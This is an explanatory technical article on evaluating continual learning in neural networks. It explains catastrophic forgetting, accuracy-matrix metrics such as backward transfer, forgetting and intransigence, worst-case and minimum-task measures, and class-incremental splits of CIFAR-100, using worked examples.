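# Continual learning metrics beyond average accuracy: worst-case, minimum-task and stability measures

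## Learning tasks in sequence and measuring the result

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models learning from a changing stream of data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it by two conditions: the data distribution shifts over time, and new learning adds to earlier knowledge instead of overwriting it. Most experiments simplify the stream into a series of tasks. A network trains on the first task up to a task boundary, the moment when training on the next task begins, and from then on has little or no access to the first task's data.

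The practical reason for learning tasks in sequence is mostly cost. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) describes large language models that developers train once, at enormous expense, even though new domains, formats and skills keep arriving after release. Retraining from scratch for every addition is too expensive. Privacy law can also rule it out, for instance where a hospital may not keep patient data for long.

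Training a neural network only on the new data fails badly because the network keeps what it has learned in one shared set of numerical weights, and training on a new task changes those weights to suit that task alone. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, found instead that even a little training on new material wiped out much of the old. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic, and it is now known as catastrophic forgetting. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

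In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) split CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes. They trained a network on one task after another without any method to prevent forgetting. Its accuracy was 80.7% after the first task, but its average over all ten tasks was 7.9% after the tenth. A network that got about 80% of the newest ten classes right and every other image wrong would score 8%, and the paper's error tables show a heavy bias towards the newest classes.

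Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting but also stops the network from learning anything new. Researchers call the ability to keep old knowledge stability and the ability to acquire new knowledge plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) describes the conflict between them in the usual way, saying that strong stability makes a model rigid and too much plasticity makes it forget. Average accuracy over tasks does not distinguish between these two failures. In an extreme example from van de Ven and colleagues, a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same 50% average as a model that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

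### Three versions of the problem

The difficulty of a sequence of tasks depends on what information the network receives with each image at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios.

In task-incremental learning, the network is always given the task identity at test time. Suppose it first learns to tell cats from dogs and later cows from horses. When tested, it receives a photograph and the information that it belongs to the cat-or-dog task, so it only has to choose between two answers. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the circumstances change. For example, the network learns to recognise a set of objects under indoor lighting, then the same objects outdoors, and at test time it isn't told which lighting applies. In class-incremental learning, the network must identify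 a photograph as a cat, dog, cow or horse without being given the task, so it must separate cats from cows although it never trained on the two together.

X denotes the inputs, C the tasks and Y the labels within a task. The function to learn maps X × C to Y in task-incremental learning, X to Y in domain-incremental learning, and X to C × Y in class-incremental learning.

In class-incremental learning, each new task adds to the classes the network must choose among. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, it chooses among ten classes after the first task and a hundred after the last, so the accuracy of random guessing drops from 10% to 1%. Accuracy also suffers because the network favours recent classes, as seen in the fine-tuning run, and because it confuses classes from different tasks. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental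 learning*, illustrate this confusion with a hypothetical case in which colour alone separates the classes within each task. The network can then learn each task without learning shape, but it needs shape to tell apart classes from different tasks.

The standard measure of forgetting is the accuracy lost on a task since an earlier point in training. In class-incremental learning, part of that loss arises because the network must choose among more classes, even if it has forgotten nothing. For each earlier stage, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues therefore restrict the network's answers to the classes introduced by that stage, and compare its current accuracy on this smaller problem with its best accuracy on it. They conclude that forgetting, measured this way, is not the main cause of low performance.

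They also trained two replay methods, which train on stored old examples alongside the new data. The two differed only in how they trained the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into the features used for classification. One compared all classes with one another, and the other compared only classes within the same task. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 20 stored images per class, the first finished at 40.6% accuracy and the second at 34.8%. With the largest memory they tried, where forgetting should matter least, the gap widened from 5.8 to 10.2 points (66.8% and 56.6%). With five images per class, the difference was within the noise (19.1% and 20.1%).

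*Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) goes further and discourages calling the whole drop forgetting, because a network cannot forget a distinction it never learned. That seems right for distinctions between tasks, but less clearly so for plain fine-tuning, where the weights that served the old tasks drift. Because of the same difficulty, Masana and colleagues made average accuracy, not forgetting, their main measure.

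### Methods and reference runs

The methods compared in later results fall into five families, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name typical members of each in *Continual Learning in Transition*. Replay stores a small set of old examples, or generates imitations of them, and mixes these with the new data. Parameter regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks; Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) is the best-known case. Distillation keeps the network's outputs close to those of a saved earlier copy, as in Learning without Forgetting (LwF). Gradient constraints alter the update step so that it interferes less with earlier tasks, as in Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM). The last family, which includes PackNet, gives each task its own share of the parameters, which later training does not change.

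Many recent methods start from a large pretrained network and train only small additions to it. Hou and colleagues describe a wider move towards language-model systems that store new knowledge outside the weights, in external memories and libraries of skills.

A score for any of these methods means little without two reference runs. Plain fine-tuning, with no countermeasure against forgetting, marks the low end, and joint training on all tasks' data at once marks the high end. Van de Ven and colleagues ran both on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, under all three scenarios. They pretrained the network's early layers on a similar dataset and then froze them. The figures are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over tasks and over ten runs.

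| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| LwF | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

EWC closes about 86% of the gap between the two reference runs when the network is given the task identity, and about 1% when it is not. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that regularisation alone gives a network no way to compare classes it was not trained on together. The domain-incremental column needs some caution because ten output units there stand for a hundred classes, so each unit covers ten unrelated kinds of object, and even joint training classifies fewer than half the images correctly.

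Neither reference run is a strict limit. One replay method in the same comparison reached 79.1% in the task-incremental scenario, slightly above joint training. For the lower reference, van de Ven and colleagues regard ten small separate networks, one per task, as a fairer baseline when the task is known. Those networks scored 76.8%, and EWC and replay both scored slightly lower.

Joint training also comes in two forms. In the run in the table, the model trained once on the data from all tasks. Masana and colleagues use incremental joint training, where each time a task arrives they train on all data seen so far, starting from the previous model. This gives a reference value at every task boundary, not only the last.

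### Three places to take a minimum

All the measures in later sections start from the model's accuracy on the evaluation images of task i after training iteration t. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, write this as A(E_i, f_t), shortened here to A(i, t). An iteration is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples, and t counts iterations from the start of the whole sequence. If t_k is the iteration at which task k ends, then A(i, t_i) is the accuracy on task i just after the network has learned it, and A(i, t_k) is the accuracy on task i after k tasks. Average accuracy is the mean of A(i, t_k) over the tasks so far, and backward transfer is the average change from A(i, t_i) to A(i, t_k) over the earlier tasks.

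A single run therefore produces a grid of accuracies, with tasks along one axis and iterations along the other. Repeating the experiment with another random seed or class order produces another grid. An invented run of three tasks shows how much the lowest accuracy depends on which entries in these grids are compared. All figures are in per cent.

| | End of task 1 | Lowest during task 2 | End of task 2 | Lowest during task 3 | End of task 3 |
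|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 10 | 85 | 40 | 80 |
| Task 2 | – | – | 88 | 20 | 70 |
| Task 3 | – | – | – | – | 30 |

The final average is 60%. The lowest final task accuracy, min_i A(i, t_k), is 30%, on task 3, which the network never learned properly. This minimum is the relevant measure if the finished model has to be usable on every task.

The minimum over time is taken along a row instead. For each earlier task, it is the lowest A(i, t) at any iteration after t_i, which is 10% for task 1 and 20% for task 2. Their mean, 15%, is the average minimum accuracy, or min-ACC. De Lange and colleagues proposed this measure after finding the stability gap, a sharp drop in accuracy on old tasks at the start of a new one, followed by partial or full recovery. The measure matters to anyone who relies on the model while it is still training. It leaves out task 3, which has only just ended,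 while the minimum over tasks at the end misses both temporary collapses. The two lows occurred during different tasks, so 15% does not describe the model at any single moment.

The third minimum is the lowest final average across repeated runs. If the same method, given the same classes in a different order, ends with an average of 45%, then 45% is the worst of the two runs. The table above cannot show this, but it is the relevant figure for someone who cannot choose the order in which new classes arrive. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much such runs can differ, using a case small enough to test every order. Six classes in three tasks of two can arrive in 6!/(2!·2!·2!) = 90 different orders. They ran all 90 on classes from CIFAR-100, and the easiest and hardest orders differed by up to 20%. Researchers commonly try three to five random orders, but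 three of the 90 chosen at random include the hardest one only about 3% of the time.

With six classes, though, moving one pair changes a third of the problem. The ten replay runs in the earlier class-incremental column each used a different random order of all hundred classes, and their reported standard error of 0.21 points implies a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Results may therefore differ little between ordinary random orders when there are many classes, but ten runs are too few to show how low the result for the worst order would be.

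A worst-case measure can also take the minimum over classes instead of tasks. In *Toward industrial use of continual learning*, written partly at the tyre maker Michelin, Konaté, Yao and colleagues (2024) look at the worst class after each task, reasoning that a quality-control system that misses one kind of defect has failed, whatever its average. They compared DER, which adds a new network for every task, with GDumb, a deliberately crude method that learns only from the stored examples. With 20 stored images per class on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, DER averaged 66.8% and GDumb 32.7%. On a summary score based on the worst class, DER scored 6.3% and GDumb 6.5%.

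That near tie is partly due to the formula. The score is the mean of the worst-class accuracies over all tasks, multiplied by one minus the difference between the highest and lowest of them. A method whose worst-class accuracy is 10% after each of ten tasks scores 10%. A method that starts at 90% and falls to 10% after the other nine scores 3.6%, although its worst-class accuracy was never lower than the first method's. CIFAR-100 also has only 100 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by a full point, and the lowest of 100 class accuracies will tend to be too low by chance. In the plain worst-class curves, which don't penalize variation between tasks, Konaté and colleagues also found that DER's lead over GDumb shrank as tasks accumulated.

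## The 2017 accuracy table and the averages drawn from it

Most figures reported for continual learners come from a table of accuracies that *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed alongside GEM, a gradient-constraint method. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato objected that most earlier work used a few large tasks and reported only average performance across them. They also wanted to measure how learning one task affects the others.

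Each time the model finishes a task, they test it on all T tasks. The result is a table R with T rows and T columns, where R(i, j) is the test accuracy on task j after the model has learned task i. In the notation used earlier, this is A(j, t_i). A row describes the model at one task boundary, and a column follows one task through the sequence. The diagonal holds the accuracy on each task just after the model has learned it. Three measures come from this table:

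- Average accuracy: ACC = (1/T) · Σ R(T, j), summed over j = 1 to T
- Backward transfer: BWT = (1/(T−1)) · Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to T−1
- Forward transfer: FWT = (1/(T−1)) · Σ [R(j−1, j) − b(j)], summed over j = 2 to T

b(j) is the accuracy on task j of an untrained network with random weights. Higher values of ACC, BWT and FWT are better. If two models have similar ACC, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato prefer the one with larger BWT and FWT.

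Forward transfer has proved the least widely applicable of the three. It measures how much better the model does than an untrained network on a task it has not yet trained on, so the tasks must share something the model can use without further training. When the pixels of handwritten digits were scrambled in a different fixed way for each task, plain fine-tuning had a forward transfer of 0.9 percentage points. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018), Riemer, Cases and colleagues could apply the measure to only one of their benchmarks. A pretrained model also needs a different baseline, because it may already do well on a task at the start. *DSCA* (2026) therefore records the accuracy on each task before any fine-tuning.

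Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also suggested testing more often, which gives the table more rows than tasks. At the extreme, the table has one row for every training example, and each column becomes a learning curve. A stability gap can show up only in these extra rows.

### A worked example on CIFAR-10

Few papers print the whole accuracy table. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prints it for four pretrained networks. The figures below are for one of them, ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network learned five tasks of two classes each in the class-incremental scenario, with a replay memory of 500 images. Each entry is a percentage accuracy averaged over twelve runs, two for each of six class orders.

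| After learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 94.00 | – | – | – | – |
| Task 2 | 88.42 | 95.17 | – | – | – |
| Task 3 | 82.25 | 84.42 | 94.58 | – | – |
| Task 4 | 78.08 | 79.58 | 75.58 | 93.83 | – |
| Task 5 | 69.33 | 74.33 | 74.83 | 77.75 | 93.42 |

ACC, the mean of the last row, is 77.9%. BWT, the mean change from the diagonal to the last row, is −20.3 points, with changes of −24.67, −20.84, −19.75 and −16.08 for tasks 1 to 4. The loss is largest for task 1, which was followed by four more tasks, and smallest for task 4, which was followed by one. Task 1 also has the lowest final accuracy, at 69.3%. Forward transfer cannot be computed because the entries above the diagonal are missing.

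The mean of the diagonal is 94.2%. Riemer and colleagues call this the learning accuracy, and *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (2023) reports it as average learning accuracy, alongside average accuracy. Other papers use names that are easy to misread. In *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (2026), "average performance" means the mean of the diagonal (94.2% here). In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), the same name and abbreviation mean the mean of the last row (77.9% here). *Stop Marginalizing My Dreams* (2026) calls the mean of the last row "last task accuracy", although the accuracy on the last task here is 93.4%. It also reports average incremental accuracy, the mean of the average accuracies at successive task boundaries.

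The formulas for lost accuracy vary too. The first of these papers, *Gradient Surgery* for short, divides the total accuracy lost by all T tasks instead of the T−1 that can have lost any, which turns 20.3 points into 16.3. Mai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*, average the change over every pair of an earlier and a later task and replace a negative result with zero. Their measure, positive backward transfer, would be zero for this table, as for any table in which losses outweigh gains. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires checking both formulas.

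### Forgetting from the best earlier reading

Where BWT starts from the diagonal, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, start from the best accuracy the task ever had. After k tasks, the forgetting of an earlier task j is

f(j) = max R(l, j) − R(k, j), with the maximum over l = 1 to k−1,

and the reported figure is the mean over the k−1 earlier tasks.

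Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a first task whose accuracy is 70% when learned, then 80%, 60% and 50% after the next three tasks. The loss is 20 points by BWT and 30 by forgetting. They argue that BWT misses the gain that came from learning the second task and was destroyed by later training. The same pattern occurs in the results of Deng and colleagues for MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones. Its accuracy on the first task rose from 79.75% to 82.42%, then fell to 59.75% by the end, a loss of 20.0 points by BWT and 22.7 by forgetting. In the ResNet-18 table, every old task had its highest accuracy when it was first learned, so forgetting is 20.3 points, the same size as BWT.

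Reporting both forgetting and BWT shows whether old tasks ever improved after they were learned. *Uniform Herding* (Subedi, 2026) compares two replay methods on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. iCaRL, an established method, had forgetting of 24.87 points and BWT of −24.87, so to within rounding every old task was at its best just after training. Uniform Herding, which reselects its stored examples after each task, had forgetting of 17.22 and BWT of −16.91, so some tasks must have improved for a while before declining, though by only 0.31 points on average.

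Taking the maximum tends to overstate forgetting, however, because each accuracy is measured on a finite set of test images, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Testing more often can raise the maximum but never lower it, so measured forgetting can grow with the number of rows even if the model is the same. BWT doesn't have this problem because its starting point is fixed.

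Papers also disagree on whether the maximum includes the final reading. Chaudhry and colleagues leave it out, so a task that ends at a new high has negative forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) follows them and treats a negative average as a sign of positive backward transfer. Subedi and *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations* include the final reading, so forgetting cannot fall below zero, and a method that improves all its old tasks gets the same score as one that leaves them unchanged. Neither version accounts for the growing number of classes, unlike cumulative forgetting, the restricted comparison by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues.

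### What the tie-breaking rule rewards

ACC, BWT and learning accuracy (LA) are tied together by a simple identity:

ACC = LA + ((T−1)/T) · BWT

For the ResNet-18 table, 94.2 − 0.8 × 20.3 gives 77.9 again. Riemer and colleagues average the change over all T tasks, so in their tables final accuracy is the sum of learning accuracy and BWT. If two models have exactly the same ACC on the same number of tasks, the one with the larger BWT has the lower learning accuracy. The BWT criterion in the 2017 rule therefore always selects the model that initially learned its tasks less well.

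If the sequence continues, a model that loses little accuracy with each new task may well be ahead after twenty more. But backward transfer (BWT) does not distinguish a model that retains what it learned from one that learned little to begin with.

Riemer and colleagues compared methods on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as a task. GEM had the best backward transfer, +14.2 points, but its learning accuracy was only 3.9% and its final accuracy 18.0%. Their own method, which combines replay with a form of meta-learning, had a backward transfer of only +6.1 points, but its learning accuracy was 69.1% and its final accuracy 75.2%. A ranking by backward transfer alone would have chosen GEM. The tie-breaking rule wouldn't have, because the two final accuracies are so far apart.

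Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results on rotated digits show a milder version of this. With one pass over each task's data, GEM had an ACC of 86% and a BWT of +5 points. With five passes, ACC rose to 89% and BWT fell to −2 points. By the identity above, learning accuracy rose from about 81% to about 91%. Longer training gave a better model with a worse BWT because accuracy on each task then had less room to rise during later training and more room to fall.

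They also trained a separate small network for each task, which makes forgetting impossible, so BWT is zero. On the scrambled digits, the first of these networks reached 18.2% accuracy and stayed there for the rest of the sequence. Random guessing among ten digits scores about 10%.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Importance of Being Lazy* that the raw drop in accuracy depends on learning accuracy, and that this has led to misleading conclusions about whether larger networks forget less. They use learning accuracy as their measure of plasticity.

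### Two learners with the same average

An invented pair of learners shows how far the rule can go wrong. Both learn four tasks, and all figures are in per cent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A, just after each task | 80 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 75.8 |
| Learner A, at the end | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70.0 |
| Learner B, just after each task | 97 | 93 | 88 | 10 | 72.0 |
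| Learner B, at the end | 95 | 90 | 85 | 10 | 70.0 |

Learners A and B both have an ACC of 70%. Learner A lost 10, 8 and 5 points on its first three tasks, for a BWT of −7.7. Learner B lost 2, 3 and 3 points, for a BWT of −2.7. If forward transfer is equal, learner B ranks higher under the 2017 rule, even though it never learned task 4.

BWT leaves out the last task because no later training can have affected it. It would not reveal the failed task earlier in the sequence either, because a task that starts and ends at 10% has lost no accuracy and pulls the average loss of accuracy towards zero. Learning accuracy is higher for learner A, but by less than four points, which is little evidence that one task has failed completely.

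Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a second measure, intransigence, for a model's inability to learn new tasks. They train a reference model on the combined data from the first k tasks and measure its accuracy a*(k) on task k. Intransigence is I(k) = a*(k) − R(k, k). If the reference model reached 75% on task 4, intransigence would be 5 points for learner A and 65 points for learner B.

Their experiments include a real counterpart to learner B. They split the ten handwritten digits of MNIST into five tasks of two and did not tell the network which task each image came from. A streamlined version of EWC had a forgetting score of only 0.08, where 1 is total loss, and an average accuracy of 55.8%. Its intransigence after the last task was 0.77. Since the reference model cannot have scored above 100%, EWC's accuracy on the last task was at most 23%. When they let EWC keep ten images of each earlier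 class, intransigence fell to 0.22 and average accuracy rose to 79.7%, but forgetting rose to 0.14. Comparing the two versions by forgetting alone would therefore favor the one without stored images, even though it learned the last task poorly.

Intransigence, I(k), measures only the newest task, so a failure on task 2 appears in I(2) but not in the figure reported at the end. A negative value is also hard to interpret. Chaudhry and colleagues read it as positive forward transfer, meaning that earlier tasks helped the model learn the new one. Yet on CIFAR-100 the lowest intransigence in their comparison, −0.30, came from plain fine-tuning with 25 stored images per class, which averaged 12.9% accuracy over all tasks. Bias towards the newest classes seems the likelier explanation, since it can raise accuracy on the newest task above that of a jointly trained network.

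### The lowest final task accuracy

The simplest way to reveal learner B's poor performance is to report the lowest final task accuracy, which is 70% for learner A and 10% for learner B. This requires no extra training or testing because it uses the same row of accuracies as ACC. Min-ACC, by contrast, requires accuracy measurements throughout training.

Another experiment by Deng and colleagues shows what the minimum adds even when BWT registers a problem. They deliberately left the second of four CIFAR-10 tasks out of the replay memory. ResNet-18 finished with accuracies of 85.83%, 0.00%, 90.50% and 79.33% on the four tasks, for an ACC of 63.9%. BWT was −37.1 points, but it would have been the same if each of the three earlier tasks had lost 37.1 points. The minimum of zero shows that the model instead failed completely on one task.

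The minimum should come from each run separately, before averaging over runs. The 69.3% in the ResNet-18 table is the lowest of five task averages, each over twelve runs. It is the average for task 1, which probably was not the worst task in every run. In any run where another task was worse, the minimum was lower than the accuracy on task 1. The mean of the twelve minima therefore cannot exceed 69.3% and is probably lower.

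The minimum also ignores every entry in the row except the lowest. A learner that ends at 95, 95, 95 and 69 ranks below learner A, although few people would choose A over it. The minimum also cannot distinguish between methods that each score 0% on at least one task. Without replay, all four networks that Deng and colleagues tested finished at 0% on every task but the last, so they all have a minimum of zero, although their ACC ranged from 15.1% to 18.4%.

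The more serious objection is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose both learners go on to a fifth task, of blurred photographs, and finish with 33% accuracy on it, where even a network trained only on that task reaches just 35%. Learner A's lowest final accuracy drops from 70% to 33%, although it does almost as well on the new task as the dedicated network. When many methods are compared, the hardest task can determine the minimum for all of them and hide differences in how much they forget.

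One remedy is to subtract a reference accuracy for each task. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations* uses the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone as the reference in a variant of forward transfer. The same reference works for the last row. If s(j) is the single-task accuracy on task j, then s(j) − R(T, j) is the shortfall after the whole sequence, and the worst task is the one with the largest shortfall. The following comparison of the two learners uses invented references for all five tasks.

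| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task reference (%) | 97 | 94 | 90 | 72 | 35 |
| Learner A, shortfall (points) | 27 | 24 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Learner B, shortfall (points) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 62 | 2 |

The blurred photographs no longer count against either learner. Learner B's worst task is still task 4, where it falls 62 points short of the reference, so the task's difficulty can't explain the result. Learner A looks worse than before. It scored 70 on every task, which is 27 points below the reference on task 1, an easy task, but almost level with it on task 4.

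The result depends on the choice of reference. In class-incremental learning, a network trained on one task distinguishes only that task's classes, while the continual learner distinguishes the classes from all tasks, so the shortfall includes confusion between tasks as well as forgetting. A jointly trained reference, like the one Chaudhry and colleagues use for intransigence, removes that difference because it also distinguishes all the classes. The reference model also needs the same amount of training as the learner. For Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated digits, a network trained on shuffled data from all tasks scored 83% after one pass and 89% after five. GEM's accuracy also improved with five passes, but its lead over this reference fell from three points to zero.

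Subtracting a reference also changes what the minimum measures. The shortfall shows how much accuracy a task lost by being learned in a sequence, which makes it suitable for comparing methods. The unadjusted 33% is more relevant to someone using the finished model on the blurred photographs, because the model still gets two out of three wrong.

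## How CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 are split into task sequences

Most class-incremental results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet follow a protocol that Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) proposed in *iCaRL*, along with the replay method of that name. At the time, they wrote, researchers had not agreed on any protocol. With ten tasks on CIFAR-100, theirs works as follows:

1. Put the 100 classes in a random order and use the same order for every method in the comparison.
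2. Cut the list into ten groups of ten classes. Each group is one task.
3. Train on the groups one after another.
4. After each group, test the network on the test images of every class it has trained on so far, without telling it which task an image belongs to.

The network is tested on 1,000 images after the first task and 10,000 after the last. This gives a curve of ten accuracies, whose mean is the average incremental accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues wanted a learner that provides a competitive classifier at any time, but their protocol tests it only at the end of each task.

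Lai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with ten class orders. Many later papers use a single order, produced by shuffling the classes with random seed 1993. *Class-Incremental Learning: A Survey* (2023) describes this as part of the protocol. Sharing one order makes methods easier to compare, but it leaves out the variation between orders that Lai and colleagues measured.

### Why the average is higher than the final accuracy

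Let A_k be the accuracy after task k on all classes seen so far. For T tasks, average incremental accuracy is (1/T) · Σ A_k, summed over k = 1 to T. If a network's accuracy after each of five tasks is 85%, 75%, 68%, 62% and 58%, its average incremental accuracy is 69.6%, although the final model classifies only 58% of the test images correctly. The average exceeds the final accuracy whenever the final accuracy is the lowest, as is usual when classes accumulate.

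In *Continuum*, Douillard and Lesort (2021) justify reporting the average anyway because two models can finish with the same accuracy even if one was better after every earlier task. That difference matters only if someone uses the model before the sequence ends, and the final accuracy can be much lower than the average. In the 2023 survey, iCaRL averaged 64.4% on ten CIFAR-100 tasks but finished at 49.5%. The two measures can also rank methods differently. WA, which corrects the bias towards new classes, had a higher average than FOSTER, which temporarily expands the network (67.1% against 66.5%), but a lower final accuracy (52.3% against 53.2%).

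Average accuracy over a task sequence is not directly comparable with the accuracy of joint training. When Rebuffi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two tasks of 50 classes, iCaRL's average was 68.6%, the same as the accuracy of the network trained on all 100 classes at once. But iCaRL's figure is the mean of a 50-class test and a 100-class test, so if it did better on the easier 50-class test, its final accuracy was below 68.6%. Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that iCaRL still falls short of joint training.

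The average also gives early tasks far more weight than late ones. The first task's test images count in every A_k, and the last task's count only in A_T. With equal tasks, the share of task j in the average is

(1/T) · Σ 1/k, summed over k = j to T.

When a dataset is split into ten equal tasks, the first task has 29.3% of the weight in average incremental accuracy and the last has 1%. If a network scores 10% on the last task instead of 90%, its final average accuracy drops by 8 points, but its average incremental accuracy drops by only 0.8. Its lowest accuracy on any task after training would be 10% or less.

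Some papers leave the accuracy measured after the first task out of the average. *Memory Efficient Class-Incremental Learning for Image Classification* (2020) does so because the network has not yet learned anything incrementally by then. In the five-task example, leaving it out lowers the average from 69.6% to 65.8%.

### Common variants

Papers write splits in different notations, which often causes confusion. The survey uses "Base-m, Inc-n" to mean m classes in the first task and n in each later one, and a base of 0 means that all tasks have the same number of classes. "B0 Inc20" is therefore five tasks of 20 classes, whereas "B0-20" in *SPARCL* (2026) means 20 tasks of five classes. *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining* (2023) writes "Bx-Ty", where y is the number of tasks after the first.

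| Variant | Effect on averages | Effect on the lowest final task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 or 20 equal tasks | More tasks usually lower the final accuracy, and the average incremental accuracy by less | Tends to fall with more tasks, because each covers fewer classes |
| First task of 50 classes, then small steps | The first task makes up half of the accuracy over all classes, but counts once in a mean over tasks | The first task is one entry among many, despite its size |
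| Task labels given at test time | Much higher | A forgotten task scores near chance for its few classes, not near zero |
| One pass over the data | Usually lower | The worst task may be one the network never learned well |
| Larger replay memory | Usually higher | Usually higher, if the worst task is an old one |
| Pretrained network | Usually much higher | The worst task may be the one least like the pretraining data |

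*Dynamic Feature Learning and Matching for Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) splits both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 into 5, 10 or 20 equal tasks, which are the usual choices. Rebuffi and colleagues tested a wider range, and iCaRL's average accuracy fell from 68.6% with two tasks to 57.0% with fifty. Over the same range, a version of LwF, which stores no examples, fell from 64.5% to 11.7%, so iCaRL's lead grew from 4 points to 45.

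Average incremental accuracy can hide much of the damage from a finer split because it also includes more early measurements, which are easy because they cover very few classes. In the survey, iCaRL lost 0.9 points of average incremental accuracy but 4.4 points of final accuracy when the split went from ten tasks to twenty. For the same model, halving each task can lower the minimum accuracy over tasks but can't raise it, because the accuracy on a ten-class task is the mean of the accuracies on its two halves.

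The other common split has a large first task of 50 classes and adds the rest in steps of 10, 5 or 2. Suppose a model reaches 80% on the first 50 classes, never forgets them, and learns nothing from ten further tasks of five classes. Its final accuracy over all classes is 40%, but its average incremental accuracy is 55.9%, because the classes it knows make up most of the early evaluations. Its mean final accuracy over the eleven tasks is only 7.3%, and its lowest is zero. A model that ends with 0% on the first task and 80% on the other ten also has 40% accuracy over all classes, but its mean over tasks is 72.7%. When all tasks have the same number of classes, accuracy over all classes equals the mean over tasks, so papers often don't say which one they use.

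Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this kind in *Hierarchical Dual-Subspace Decoupling for Continual Learning in Vision–Language Models*. They tested L2P++, which trains small extra inputs called prompts for a frozen pretrained network. On CIFAR-100, split into a first task of 50 classes and later tasks of five classes each, L2P++ had an average incremental accuracy of 58.6% and a final accuracy of 18.0%. The hypothetical model that learned nothing after the first task has a similar average and more than twice the final accuracy.

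The split can also reverse the ranking of two methods. ADAM-Adapter adapts a pretrained network to the first task and then freezes it. In the same comparison, it finished at 58.1% and L2P++ at 68.7% with twenty equal tasks. When the first task had 50 classes, ADAM-Adapter finished at 76.9%, nearly 59 points ahead of L2P++. ADAM-Adapter does most of its learning in the first task, so it benefits when that task contains half the classes.

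The number of later steps still matters when the first task is large. *Looking through the past* (Khan, Cygert et al., 2023) divided the remaining 50 classes into 5, 10 and 25 steps. The average incremental accuracy of LwF was 51.4%, 43.6% and 22.6%, respectively. The paper's own method, which replays generated features of old classes, reached 59.1%, 58.0% and 53.8%.

"Split-CIFAR-100" can refer to a task-incremental or a class-incremental test. Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026) use both in *CARES*, a paper on choosing which examples to store. In the task-incremental test, with twenty tasks of five classes, task labels and 100 stored images, their method finished at 61.6% accuracy. In the class-incremental test, with five tasks of twenty classes, no task labels and 200 stored images, it finished at 14.3%. They warn against comparing absolute accuracies between the two. Random guessing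 scores 20% in the task-incremental test and 1% in the class-incremental test, so a lowest task accuracy of 20% is no better than chance in the former but would be a fairly good result in the latter.

In online continual learning, the network sees each new training image once, apart from any copies it replays. The survey instead trained for 170 passes over each task's data. Its plain replay baseline finished ten tasks at 41.0% with 2,000 stored images. In *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026), plain replay finished at 21.4% with 5,000. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the number of passes does not explain the whole gap. But *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested many methods within one software library, also found large drops when only a single pass was allowed.

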